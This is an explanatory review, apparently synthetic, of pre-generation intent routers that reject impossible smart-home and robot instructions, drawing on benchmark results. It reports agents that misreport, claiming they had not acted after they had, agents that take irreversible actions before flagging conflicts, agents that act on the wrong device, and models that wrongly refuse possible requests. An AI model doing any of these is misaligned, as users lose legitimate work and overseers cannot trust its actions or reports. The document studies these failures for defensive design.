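# Pre-execution intent routing: rejecting instructions an LLM agent cannot carry out before it generates any action

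## What does it mean to screen an instruction before an agent generates anything?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. An LLM agent uses such a model to turn instructions into commands, code or tool calls, which other software runs to change something outside the conversation, such as turning on a lamp or making a payment. Pre-execution intent routing is a safeguard that checks an instruction before the model writes any command. A component called an intent router compares the instruction with a record of what exists and what can be done at that moment. If no part of the instruction is possible, the system refuses it without generating a command, which is called early rejection. If at least one part is possible, the instruction goes on to the model.

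*Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses "pre-execution intent routing" to describe the first stage of DS-IA, a smart-home framework. In one of its examples, a simulated home has a dehumidifier in the study. The user tells the agent, "Set the intensity of the dehumidifiers to 0 in the store room." It is unclear from the paper whether the home has no store room or just no dehumidifier in it. This section assumes the room is missing, but in either case the agent should report an error and do nothing.

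### From a sentence to a command

To act in a home, an agent needs an environment state, a record of what exists and what can be done now. Jin and colleagues write it as *S* = {*R*, *D*, *C*}, where *R* is the set of rooms; *D* is the set of devices, each tied to a room; and *C* is the set of functions each device currently offers. *D* and *C* are indexed by time because people move devices and the available functions change.

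The model sees all of this only through a snapshot, a text copy of the state at one moment. The store-room case comes from *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated homes. Its snapshots list devices and their states, for example a master bedroom light that is off, with brightness 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. A second list gives the functions the model may call. For one home, the two lists together run to more than 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

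The user's sentence follows the lists, and the model answers with a line that names a room, a device, a function and a value. For example, "Set the brightness of the light on the balcony to 50" becomes `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)`. Some requests also require the current settings in the snapshot. When a user wants the study's dehumidifier 32% higher, the correct line is `study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(70)`, and the model has to calculate the 70 from the current setting.

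An instruction is executable if available actions can fulfil all of it. For a single action, this means that the room is in *R*, the device is in that room, and the function is on the device's list. An unexecutable instruction, also called invalid or infeasible in benchmarks, is one that no available action can fulfil. The room or device may be missing, as in the store room example, or the device may lack the function, as when a user asks a fan that offers only on, off and swing to run faster. Whether an instruction is executable depends on the home and can change over time. The store room instruction would become executable if the home had a store room with a dehumidifier in it.

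A mixed instruction contains both possible and impossible requests. One example from Li and colleagues asks the agent to cool the guest bedroom to 16 degrees, turn off the study lights, lower the media player on the balcony, set the master bedroom's dehumidifier to 60, and heat the bathroom to 27 degrees. The balcony and master-bedroom requests are impossible in that home, so the expected output is three commands and two error markers, in the order of the requests. A router that refused the whole instruction would block the three possible actions, so the rule is to forward any instruction with at least one possible part to the agent.

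### Acting on the wrong thing

Jin and colleagues gave the store-room request to SAGE, an earlier smart-home agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. SAGE produced `study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)`. The line is well formed and refers to an existing device that supports the function, but that device is in the wrong room.

This is hallucinated execution, in which the agent issues a command for a thing or function that does not exist, or acts on something else in its place. Jin and colleagues call this case forced grounding, meaning that the agent substitutes the nearest existing thing for the missing one. They attribute it to the model matching "store room" by meaning to the closest valid name. That is plausible, but the output they print shows only the command, not how the model arrived at it.

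If the model had written `store_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)`, that would also have been a hallucination, but a much less troublesome one. No such device exists, so the software would normally return an error, and the agent could tell the user. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this a clean failure, in which the action does not take effect and a signal comes back. In a silent failure, the action takes effect on the wrong target and nothing signals a problem.

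His experiments on edits to program files show how much the form of a command can affect whether it silently does the wrong thing or stops. Edits that addressed code by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files once the contents had shifted by a single line. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never silently corrupted a file when ambiguous matches were refused, because they failed to find their text and stopped. The study command resembles a line-number edit because it points to a real location but doesn't indicate what the user meant to find there.

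### Where a check can sit

A check can come at three points: on the instruction before generation, on the generated action before it runs, or on the result afterwards.

At the first point, the router can compare the user's own words with the snapshot. "Store room" matches no room on the list, so the router rejects the request before the model writes a command. The router can also check the whole request before any part of it has been carried out and might need to be undone. But it can't check the command, which doesn't exist yet. Even if the router correctly passes a request about the study light, the model can still write a wrong command.

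Some obstacles also cannot be detected this early. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair has one version that the agent should carry out and one, changed in a single respect, that it should decline. In 166 pairs (63%), the reason to decline is detectable from the request or the list of tools. In the other 97, the agent can find it only by using the tools, for example when one fails or two records disagree. These shares do not estimate how often each case occurs in practice, because the benchmark spreads its tasks almost evenly over eight scenarios, and in five of them the reason is detectable before any tool is used. A router with a full snapshot might also catch some conflicts that agents in the benchmark have to look up.

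A post-generation verifier checks each action after the model writes it and before it runs. Its advantage is precision. Althoubi built one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system, and tested it on 9,930 of them. Two of its checks, whether the program exists and whether the command parses, rejected none of the 1,986 valid commands and caught half of the invalid ones, because two of the test set's four equally large classes of error are of these kinds. Also checking each option against the program's help text raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8%, but it wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid commands. If the router passes a request and the model then invents a function for the study light, the verifier can catch the mistake.

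SAGE's command would pass such a check because the study exists, it has a dehumidifier, and the dehumidifier accepts an intensity. The model dropped the words "store room" when it wrote the command, and a verifier that reads only the command and the state cannot recover them. Althoubi says explicitly that his verifier has no access to intent and judges only whether the action as written can run validly and unambiguously. A designer could also give the verifier the original sentence, but it would then have to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing, which a lookup cannot do.

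Only a check on the result can show what actually happened. A lock may jam or a device may drop off the network after every earlier check has passed. In Home Assistant's *Conversation API*, the text interface of a home-automation system, the reply to a completed command lists the targets that succeeded and those that failed. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes agents that cannot tell whether an action worked, because a web page is out of date or a tool returns an unclear response. A check on the result can also mistake forced grounding for success. The study's dehumidifier did go to 0, so it would appear on the list of targets that succeeded.

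The other weakness of a late check is that the agent may act before it. Liu and colleagues found seven models that cancelled a flight before they flagged contradictory instructions for rebooking it. In 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have declined), the agent acted and then claimed it had not. Where the obstacle appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received a warning in a tool's output.

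The term "pre-execution" has a second use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, applies it to checks on a complete plan before its first action runs. These checks come after the agent has generated the plan. The survey's "runtime" checks, which examine each action just before it runs, also come after generation. An intent router acts before the agent generates anything, so "pre-generation" would describe it more exactly.

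### Four reasons for not acting

An agent may have good reason to hold back from a request it could carry out. These reasons differ in what determines whether they apply and in what the agent should do next.

| Reason | Example in a home | What settles it | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible here | Set a dehumidifier in a store room that does not exist | The environment state | Refuse and name what is missing |
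| Ambiguous | "Turn off the dehumidifier", with one in the study and one in the bathroom | The user's meaning | Ask |
| Harmful | Close the garage door while someone stands under it | The consequences | Refuse, although the door works |
| Not permitted | Unlock the front door without the approval that the household requires | A policy and a record of approval | Wait for approval |

The gate mainly checks whether an instruction can be carried out, not whether carrying it out is safe. An inventory of rooms and functions can show that a garage door closes on command, but not that closing it now would injure someone. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for robots. It studies harmless requests that a robot cannot properly carry out, and treats malicious and dangerous instructions as a separate line of work.

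Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use "authority gap" for cases where the next step would create a commitment or a high-impact change and the user has not clearly approved that exact step. They argue that a policy tied to specific tools should define which steps count as commitments or high-impact changes, so that the model does not have to guess from the wording. They call missing details a "specification gap" and treat it separately. For example, "Give Sarah a bonus" leaves open which Sarah, how much and why, and the remedy is to ask about those fields.

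Instructions can be impossible for more reasons than the store room example shows. Yeke and colleagues distinguish a missing object ("Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view) from a missing capability (asking a robot that has only a camera and a gripper whether an orange smells bad). A record of objects and functions covers both. With "Put the keyboard inside the cup", both objects are present but the keyboard is too big, and an inventory may not include sizes. They would also have a robot decline to turn off a monitor that is already off, although that request passes under the definition of executability above, because the function exists and calling it does no harm.

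How well agents hold back depends on the reason they should. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, none with a separate router, on pairs of tasks, one possible and one altered so that the agent should decline it. They counted a pair as correct only if the agent carried out the first and declined the second. The models averaged 67% when a necessary tool was missing and about 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or in conflict. Whether the obstacle appeared before or during the task did not predict the difficulty. A good score on impossible requests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will hold back when it should for other reasons.

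### Out-of-scope detection in voice assistants

Designers of speech systems faced a version of this problem long before LLMs. *Topic classification and verification modeling for out-of-domain utterance detection* (Kawahara, Lane and colleagues, 2004) combined a classifier for the topic of an utterance with a test of whether the utterance belonged to the system's domain. *Detecting Out-Of-Domain Utterances Addressed to a Virtual Personal Assistant* (Tur, Deoras and Hakkani-Tür, 2014) studied requests to Microsoft's Cortana that no existing domain covered, which it called orphans. For example, an entertainment assistant that handles films, music and games might hear "when is the yankees game tonight", a clear request that falls outside its domains. The paper's classifier had to tell orphans from ordinary web searches, and it relied more on how people phrased a request than on its subject.

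Every gate faces a trade-off between letting in bad requests and turning away good ones, which work at Amazon had already made explicit. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, sorted Alexa utterances into 21 domains or none. They tracked false acceptance, the share of out-of-domain utterances that the system wrongly lets in, and false rejection, the share of legitimate ones that it turns away. The counterparts for an intent router are the rejection rate, the share of unexecutable instructions that it correctly refuses, and the false refusal rate, the share of executable ones that it wrongly refuses. A third measure, valid success, is the share of executable instructions that the system carries out exactly as required. With no limit on false acceptance, Kim and Kim's joint model let in 9.75% of out-of-domain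 utterances at an overall accuracy of 91.06%. Holding false acceptance to 5% lowered accuracy to 90.38% with their best training method and to 88.43% without it.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the main public test of the period. The test has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or updating a to-do list, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries that fit none of them and should get a fallback message. BERT, a language model much smaller than today's, classified the queries that fit an intent with at least 96% accuracy when trained with out-of-scope examples as an extra class. No system recognised more than 66% of the out-of-scope queries. Larson and colleagues considered missing an out-of-scope query the worse error, because the user then gets an answer to a different question,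 whereas an unnecessary fallback message only prompts the user to try again.

All of these systems tested a request against a fixed list of product functions. The store-room request would pass such a test, since adjusting a dehumidifier is an ordinary smart-home function. Home Assistant uses separate error codes, returning `no_intent_match` when a sentence fits no known intent and `no_valid_targets` when the area, device or entity does not exist. A classifier can learn to predict `no_intent_match` from example sentences alone. To predict `no_valid_targets`, it needs the home's current inventory, because the correct answer to the same sentence changes when someone moves the dehumidifier to another room.

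## What do models do with an impossible instruction when nothing screens it?

Without a router, the model that writes the command also has to detect when no correct command exists. The snapshot in its prompt usually contains the information it needs. In tests, some models never refuse impossible requests, while others refuse almost nine in ten. But even the better models refuse requests they could have carried out.

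### How often models refuse

HomeBench, the source of the store-room example, tests models on both possible and impossible instructions. Li and colleagues built it from 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices of at least 10 types. A program assigns devices to each room by fixed rules and lists the ones it leaves out. For example, a living room with a humidifier never gets a dehumidifier, so a request to adjust a dehumidifier there is certain to be impossible. The researchers generated possible commands from the devices present and impossible ones from missing devices and missing functions. GPT-3.5 then turned the commands into colloquial sentences.

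The test set has 17,366 instructions: 6,187 valid and 6,765 invalid requests for a single device, 245 valid and 97 invalid requests for several devices, and 4,072 mixed requests. These proportions do not come from records of real use, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people give impossible instructions.

Every model received the full snapshot and a prompt telling it to refuse by writing `error_input` for any device or attribute that does not exist. Li and colleagues ran each model once with this prompt alone and once with four worked examples added, including refusals. The table gives the results for single-device requests, in percent.

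| Model | Rejection rate, no examples | Rejection rate, four examples | Valid success, no examples | Valid success, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 14.07 | 30.40 | 66.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14.04 | 69.33 | 41.28 | 77.24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.47 | 35.77 | 42.90 | 82.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.05 | 58.58 | 71.08 | 80.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.74 | 84.18 | 65.67 | 76.48 |
| GPT-4o | 79.07 | 87.10 | 46.74 | 74.25 |
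| o3-mini | 45.43 | 88.36 | 27.57 | 83.77 |

These are 2025 results, and developers have since replaced all of these models. *SMH-Bench* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A rejection rate has to be read alongside valid success, because a model that answered `error_input` to everything would reject every impossible request but carry out none of the possible ones. Without examples, GPT-4o refused 79% of impossible requests but carried out only 47% of possible ones. Adding examples raised both figures, so they did more than make the model refuse more often.

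Larger models were not reliably better at refusing. When given examples, Qwen2.5-72B carried out more valid requests than the 32B version but refused only about half as many invalid ones. Google's Gemma 2 27B also refused fewer impossible requests than the 9B version (11.06% versus 21.67%).

### Why GPT-4o scored zero on several impossible requests

Given no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.0% on the 97 requests in which every part was impossible, and the paper's abstract presents this as evidence that leading models cannot handle such requests. But GPT-4o's F1 on the same requests, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 55.19 out of 100. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the model's outputs that are correct and recall *R* is the share of the required outputs that the model produced.

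The gap comes from how the benchmark counts refusals. Its sample answer to three impossible requests in one sentence is `error_input` written three times. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses HomeBench as one of its tests, confirms that the official scorer requires one error per impossible part. The model's output must match the reference exactly, including the number of repeats, so a model that answers a three-part impossible request with a single `error_input` fails even though it has taken no wrong action in the home.

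Suppose a model answered each of the 97 requests with a single error marker. The requests involve 2.30 devices on average, so a fully correct set of answers would contain about 223 markers. The model's 97 markers would all be correct, giving a precision of 1, a recall of about 0.43, an F1 of about 61 and a success rate of 0%. GPT-4o's score is close to that. It probably recognised most of the requests as impossible but wrote too few markers, though Li and colleagues do not print its answers. The run with examples supports this explanation, because one example shows a mixed request answered with two markers, and GPT-4o's success rate rose to 61.86%.

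Qwen2.5-7B also scored 0.0% on these requests without examples, but the same explanation doesn't apply. Its F1 was also 0.00, so it produced no correct refusals.

Exact scoring also penalizes mixed requests for being long. They involve 6.2 devices on average, and o3-mini, the best model, got 38.49% of them completely right with an F1 of 85.57. If a model handled each part correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would get about 40% of six-part requests right, so we should expect a low success rate even from a model that is fairly good at each part.

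### Mistakes in both directions

Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors by cause, and their counts match the run with four examples. On valid single-device requests it failed 1,593 times:

- In 805 cases it judged a possible request impossible.
- In 668 cases the output broke the required format.
- In 120 cases it misread or overlooked something in the snapshot.

In one case of the first kind, the user asked for the master-bedroom light to be set to 50% brightness. The snapshot listed the light as off, and GPT-4o answered `error_input`. The light was available, and the correct command was `master_bedroom.light.set_brightness(50)`. According to Li and colleagues, the model assumed the light couldn't be operated because it was off.

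GPT-4o wrongly refused 13.0% of the valid single-device requests (805) and failed to refuse 12.9% of the invalid ones (873). A safeguard that only made it more cautious would reduce the missed refusals but might increase the wrong ones.

The format errors are less serious. In the printed example, GPT-4o wrote `set_mode("fan_only")` where the reference has `set_mode(fan_only)`, and the quotation marks alone made the answer wrong. Errors of this type occur in 10.8% of valid single-device requests, so the success figures for valid requests somewhat understate how often the model chose the right action.

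The paper classifies all 873 missed refusals as in-context attention errors, meaning that the model failed to account for something in the prompt. In one example, a user asks to set the air purifier in the storage room to strong mode, but that room has no air purifier. GPT-4o wrote `store_room.airpurifiers.set_mode(high)`. This is hallucinated execution but not forced grounding, because the command names the missing device and would normally return an error.

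Li and colleagues do not separate missed refusals of this relatively harmless kind from those in which the model acted on a real device in the wrong place, so the 12.9% is an upper limit on GPT-4o's forced grounding in these requests. Another printed example adds to the uncertainty because the user asks about the media player on the balcony, but the reference answer adjusts the one in the living room. This is either a misprint or a wrong label.

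### Removing what the task needs

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated household robots, comes closer to separating invented objects from substituted ones. It tested 12 models on 2,574 prompts from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model received a task and a text list of the objects in the scene, with their current and possible states. It had to write formal goals, such as the light being on or the book being on the shelf. In a complete robot, planning software would turn these goals into movements, but the study stopped at the goals.

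The researchers started with tasks that matched their scenes, then created mismatches. In one version, they removed a single object the task needed. In another, which they call a scene-task contradiction, they replaced the whole scene with objects from an unrelated one, leaving nothing the task needed. A robot told to put soap into the washing machine might find only a table and a plate. The researchers counted an empty plan or a refusal as correct in both versions.

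The table shows how often missing objects appeared in the models' goals in VirtualHome, in percent. The last column gives the share of refusals or empty plans among the contradiction outputs that named no missing object.

| Model | Missing object named, one removed | Missing object named, all removed | Refused or empty, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.27 | 20.08 | 73.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.53 | 40.07 | 66.44 |
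| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.86 | 61.89 | 43.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.74 | 60.10 | 18.99 |
| Mistral Large | 54.64 | 67.75 | 17.33 |

In the contradiction version, GPT-4o named 60.91% of the missing objects in VirtualHome but only 9.87% in BEHAVIOR, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash named none. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tasks are written. BEHAVIOR's descriptions are close to the required goals, while a VirtualHome task such as writing an email leaves the model to work out which objects are involved, and it fills the gaps with objects that are not there.

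These rates count a hallucination only when a model uses an object that is not in the scene, so they leave out cases where it substitutes one that is. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had only a shower, set the goal of turning on the shower. Another noted there was no cat to pick up, then chose to hold a pair of trousers instead. Both are examples of forced grounding, and the second shows that a model can recognise the problem and still continue.

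The last column roughly shows how common such substitutions are. When nothing the task needs is present, a plan that isn't empty and names no missing object must use something else that is present. Such plans made up 26% of these outputs for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% for Mistral Large. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still do a good deal of forced grounding.

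The results are harder to interpret for the version with one object removed. In that version, only 3% to 20% of the outputs that named no missing object were refusals or empty plans. But if the soap is missing and the washing machine is still there, part of the task may be possible, and a partial plan might suit the user better than none.

### Other reasons a robot should hold back

Newer models did poorly on a broader test. Yeke and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models photographs from five robotics datasets and asked them to plan as a robot would. The benchmark has 1,250 images and 6,069 instructions. The right response to every instruction is to abstain, by declining or asking for clarification.

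Its taxonomy has eight categories. The earlier examples of the rubber duck, the orange, the keyboard and the switched-off monitor illustrate four of them: a missing object, a missing capability, a physical impossibility and a false premise. The others are:

- an ambiguous object, as in "Move the wooden block" when there are several blocks;
- an underspecified request, such as "Move that over there" with nothing to show what "that" is;
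- a subjective request, such as one for the user's favourite drink;
- contradictory requirements, such as handing over a block without touching it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each image in a structured form, fixed rules found suitable objects for each category, and templates supplied the wording. GPT-5.4 Mini classified each response as an action or an abstention, and agreed with human labels on 97.5% of 200 test responses. The table gives abstention rates in percent.

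| Model | All categories | Missing object | Missing capability | Ambiguous object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 75.2 | 44.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 59.4 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 | 47.7 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5 | 31.7 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2 | 23.2 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

The missing-object column is closest to the store-room case, and most models did better there than overall. It should be one of the easier categories, because the missing objects would look out of place in the scene. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, abstained less often than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three categories shown.

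Yeke and colleagues also grouped GPT-5.4's failures by behaviour. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily among several possible targets. In 430 cases it invented a target, for example by describing how it would pick up a red card that was not there. In 90, it took a similar-looking object, such as a toy apple in place of a real one. The groups overlap, and the researchers used a model to draw the boundaries between them.

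Another 287 failures were plans to search for the object and pick it up once found. These are mild failures, and perhaps sensible responses from a robot that has seen only one photograph. A bigger limitation is that the benchmark contains no instructions the robot should carry out, so it can show that models act too readily, but not whether a more cautious model would still be useful.

### Why models go ahead anyway

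The prompt itself may push a model to act, and this explanation has the strongest experimental support. Yeke and colleagues' default prompt told the model to say what it would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented". On a subset of 1,000 instructions, they tried a prompt that described abstention as valid and listed the situations that call for it. GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 88.3%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's rose from 18.2% to 90.8%. Adding worked examples raised the rates slightly further, to 88.6% and 93.6%.

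The test has two weaknesses. Besides allowing the models to abstain, the new prompt listed the kinds of problem in the benchmark, which showed them what to look for. The test also included no executable instructions, so the researchers could not measure how many valid requests the models would now refuse. HomeBench shows that permission to refuse is not always enough. Its prompt gave every model instructions for refusing, but Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the 6,765 impossible single-device requests until it saw examples. This result weakens Jin and colleagues' suggestion that forced grounding happens because an agent has no way to reject a request, at least as a complete explanation.

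Li and colleagues emphasise the length of the prompt. A model needs only one match to find a device that exists, but it has to rule out every entry in the snapshot to establish that a device is missing. They observe that the models known to handle long texts well also did best on invalid requests, but those models differ from the others in many other ways. Their attempt to shorten the prompt by retrieving only the relevant rooms does not settle whether length is the cause, because the retrieval step often supplied the wrong rooms.

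Chakraborty and colleagues' results suggest that the length of the object list is not the whole problem. Some of their printed examples list only three objects, and models still planned around a washing machine that was not among them. In a follow-up, the researchers told three small models which objects in their first answers were missing and asked them to try again. In the contradiction version, the share of missing objects that the models named fell from 66–71% to 25–42%. A long list alone can't explain why a model names an object again after being told it is absent.

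The written reasoning of two small models, versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, shows how this can happen. One wrote that no washing machine was listed, then concluded that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". *SimuHome* (2025), another smart-home benchmark, scores failing to detect a contradiction and mishandling a detected one as separate errors.

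More reasoning does not reliably help models recognize impossible instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of Yeke and colleagues' instructions with reasoning off and 9.8% at the highest setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on VirtualHome's contradictions with its thinking mode on, naming more missing objects (62%) than with it off (47%), although thinking made it better at ignoring irrelevant objects mentioned in the task. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that improving a model's reasoning increases its tool hallucinations. On HomeBench, however, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused more than twice as many impossible requests as DeepSeek-V3 when neither was given examples. HomeBench's prompt provided a way to refuse and Yeke and colleagues' default prompt did not, which might explain the difference, but no one has tested this.

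The last explanation is that similar names mislead the model, as Jin and colleagues suggest for "store room" and "study room". Agents need to match names by meaning. In the air-purifier request, the user said "storage room" and the snapshot listed `store_room`, and an agent that required identical words would be of little use. The same flexibility could lead an agent to the wrong room when the right one does not exist.

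None of these studies tests that directly. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced object names with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket", and found that models often recognised the object but went back to the old name. However, the renamed object was still the right one. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes near-duplicate names such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids` among its 100 synthetic tools, but it is about which tool an agent chooses. A direct test would give an agent the same impossible request in two homes, identical except that one has a room with a name similar to the one requested, and compare how often the agent acts in the wrong room.

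## How does a router classify an instruction against the environment state?

DS-IA (Dual-Stage Intent-Aware), a smart-home framework by Jin and colleagues, has two stages. The first, the intent router, uses a language model to classify each part of a request as possible or impossible given the snapshot. In the second, a language model writes the commands, and ordinary code checks them one by one. Jin and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both stages in the HomeBench tests.

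### What makes an action feasible

An action is a tuple (*r*, *d*, *f*, *v*) of a room, a device, a function and, if the function needs one, a value. The command `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` corresponds to (balcony, light, set_brightness, 50). An action is feasible in the environment state *S* if the room exists, the device is in that room and the device currently offers the function.

The last condition concerns the individual device rather than its type. Li and colleagues gave each device in HomeBench a few basic functions and added others at random, so one home's bedroom fan may accept a speed setting while another's does not. Knowing what fans usually do is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular fan accepts one.

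DS-IA's objective allows only sequences in which every action is feasible. If *U* is the user's instruction and *A* is a sequence of actions, one way to write it is:

> choose *A* to maximise P(*A* | *U*, *S*), subject to every action in *A* being feasible in *S*

Here P(*A* | *U*, *S*) is the probability that the user wants *A*, given the instruction *U* and the state *S*. A language model already does something like the first half by producing likely commands. The constraint removes likely-looking commands that refer to things that do not exist.

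But the constraint alone does not prevent forced grounding and may even encourage it. In the store-room example, it removes `store_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)`, and the most likely remaining command may well be the one for the study's dehumidifier, which is feasible but wrong. The system therefore needs to be able to return an error marker instead of an action, and to tell when the marker is better than the best feasible command. This requires comparing the user's words with the state, which the router does.

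### Stage 1: judging the request

The router's prompt has four parts. It tells the model that it is an intent analyser and should strictly evaluate whether the home can carry out the command. It then gives the snapshot, followed by three questions to answer for each operation in the request:

1. Does the room exist?
2. Is the device in that room?
3. Does the device support the requested action or attribute?

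The last part sets the output format, a JSON object (structured text that other software can read). The object contains an overall flag, `all_valid`, and a list of operations, each with a `valid` field and a `reason` field.

The router labels each request valid, mixed or wholly invalid. If `all_valid` is true, the request is valid. If it is false, the request could be mixed or wholly invalid, so the software checks each operation. If at least one has `valid: true`, the request is mixed and goes on to stage 2 with only its valid operations. If every operation is invalid, the system returns `error_input` and stops. DS-IA rejected the store-room request early in this way.

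The order of the output fields in the prompt could affect how well the router classifies instructions. A language model generates text in sequence, so if it writes `valid` before `reason`, as the prompt lists them, it produces the verdict before the explanation. A developer can still use the explanation to see what the model treated as missing, but it can't help the model reach the verdict. Putting `reason` first would allow that, though Jin and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two orders.

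The printed template for stage 1 includes the status of the devices but not the list of functions, so the model has to infer the answer to the third question from the attributes in the snapshot. This is often possible. For example, if a fan's entry shows its swing setting but no speed, the fan probably has no speed control. But some functions in HomeBench, such as sending a robot vacuum cleaner to its charger, are not settings, and a device's status may not show whether it offers them. The generator in stage 2 gets both the device status and the list of functions.

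Tests on engineering problems give some support for asking about feasibility separately. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set loads on beams and speeds of spinning disks at known percentages above or below the point of failure. They tested 12 models in 4,860 calls. A model could recognise an impossible design when asked only whether it was feasible, yet accept the same design and report the problem as "solved" when asked for a full answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 did best on the feasibility question alone: among new designs, they turned down all the impossible ones and none that were feasible. Changing the answer format or the wording about when to decline also raised rejection on the original beams, but not consistently on new designs.

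This supports the division of labour in DS-IA only indirectly, because judging a beam requires a calculation, while judging a request about a dehumidifier mostly requires reading a list carefully. The models that did best on the feasibility question are also far more capable than the 7B model that Jin and colleagues used as a router.

### Stage 2: writing and checking the commands

Valid and mixed requests reach stage 2 in the user's original wording. Its prompt is nearly identical to the one Li and colleagues used to test models without a router. It includes the same instruction to write `error_input` for anything that does not exist, so the generator can also refuse.

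Jin and colleagues describe the router's reasoning as a guide for the generator, but their printed template has no field for that reasoning. It is therefore unclear how the generator receives the reasoning and how much weight it should give to the router's verdicts.

Once the generator has written its commands, code checks each one in a fixed order:

```
for each generated action (r, d, f, v):
    if r is not a room in the home:        output error_input
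    else if d is not in room r:            output error_input
    else if d does not offer function f:   output error_input
    else:                                  output the action
```

Jin and colleagues call this a cascade verifier because each lookup depends on the one before it. It runs after generation, so DS-IA has one check before generation and one after. The code makes almost the same three checks as the router, but on an exact command instead of a sentence. It doesn't have to interpret "storage room", and it always gives the same result for the same command and snapshot.

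The room, device and function checks do not test the value an instruction sets. If the snapshot gives a lamp's brightness range as 0 to 100, a command to set it to 500 still passes all three checks unless the function check also compares the value with the range.

Replacing a failed action with `error_input`, instead of deleting it, keeps one output entry for each requested action. If a user asks for three things and the second is impossible, the output still has three entries, and the second shows which request failed. Deleting the failed action would leave two entries, and downstream software could not determine from the list alone whether the user had asked for a third thing.

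The marker doesn't explain the failure, so to tell the user that the kitchen has no dehumidifier, the system has to find the matching `reason` in the router's output. This works only if the router's list and the generator's list have the same parts in the same order. A request such as "turn off all the lights" could break the match, because the router might treat it as one operation while the generator writes a command for each light.

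### A mixed request, step by step

Jin and colleagues illustrate the framework with a request that involves a bedroom lamp, a missing kitchen dehumidifier and the lock on the front door. Suppose the user wants the lamp and the dehumidifier on and the door locked. The home has a kitchen, but no dehumidifier in it. The router's output might look like this:

```json
{
  "operations": [
    {"valid": true,  "reason": "the bedroom has a lamp that can be turned on"},
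    {"valid": false, "reason": "the kitchen has no dehumidifier"},
    {"valid": true,  "reason": "the front door has a lock"}
  ],
  "all_valid": false
}
```

Two of the three operations are valid, so the router labels the request mixed and sends it to stage 2. The generator may write `error_input` for the dehumidifier on its own. The table shows what happens if it writes a command instead.

| Part of the request | Generated command | Result of the checks | Final output |
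|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom lamp | `bedroom.lamp.turn_on()` | Passes all three | `bedroom.lamp.turn_on()` |
| Kitchen dehumidifier | `kitchen.dehumidifier.turn_on()` | Room exists, device missing | `error_input` |
| Front door | `hallway.front_door.lock()` | Passes all three | `hallway.front_door.lock()` |

The lamp comes on, the door locks, and the system can report one failure. The router blocked nothing here because its label changes the outcome only when it finds every part of a request impossible. Mixed requests therefore depend on stage 2 for filtering.

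This approach assumes that the parts of a request are independent. That is reasonable for HomeBench, which builds its mixed requests by picking commands at random. It would be wrong for a request to turn on the oven and set a timer to turn it off again. If the timer were missing, DS-IA would, under its rules, turn on the oven and return an error marker for the timer.

### Wrong passes and wrong rejections

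A router can err by passing an impossible request or by rejecting a possible one. Suppose the user asks only to turn on the kitchen dehumidifier, and the router wrongly marks this impossible request valid. The generator writes `kitchen.dehumidifier.turn_on()`, the device check fails, and the system returns `error_input`. The user gets the same answer as if the router had rejected the request, but the system makes one unnecessary call to the generator.

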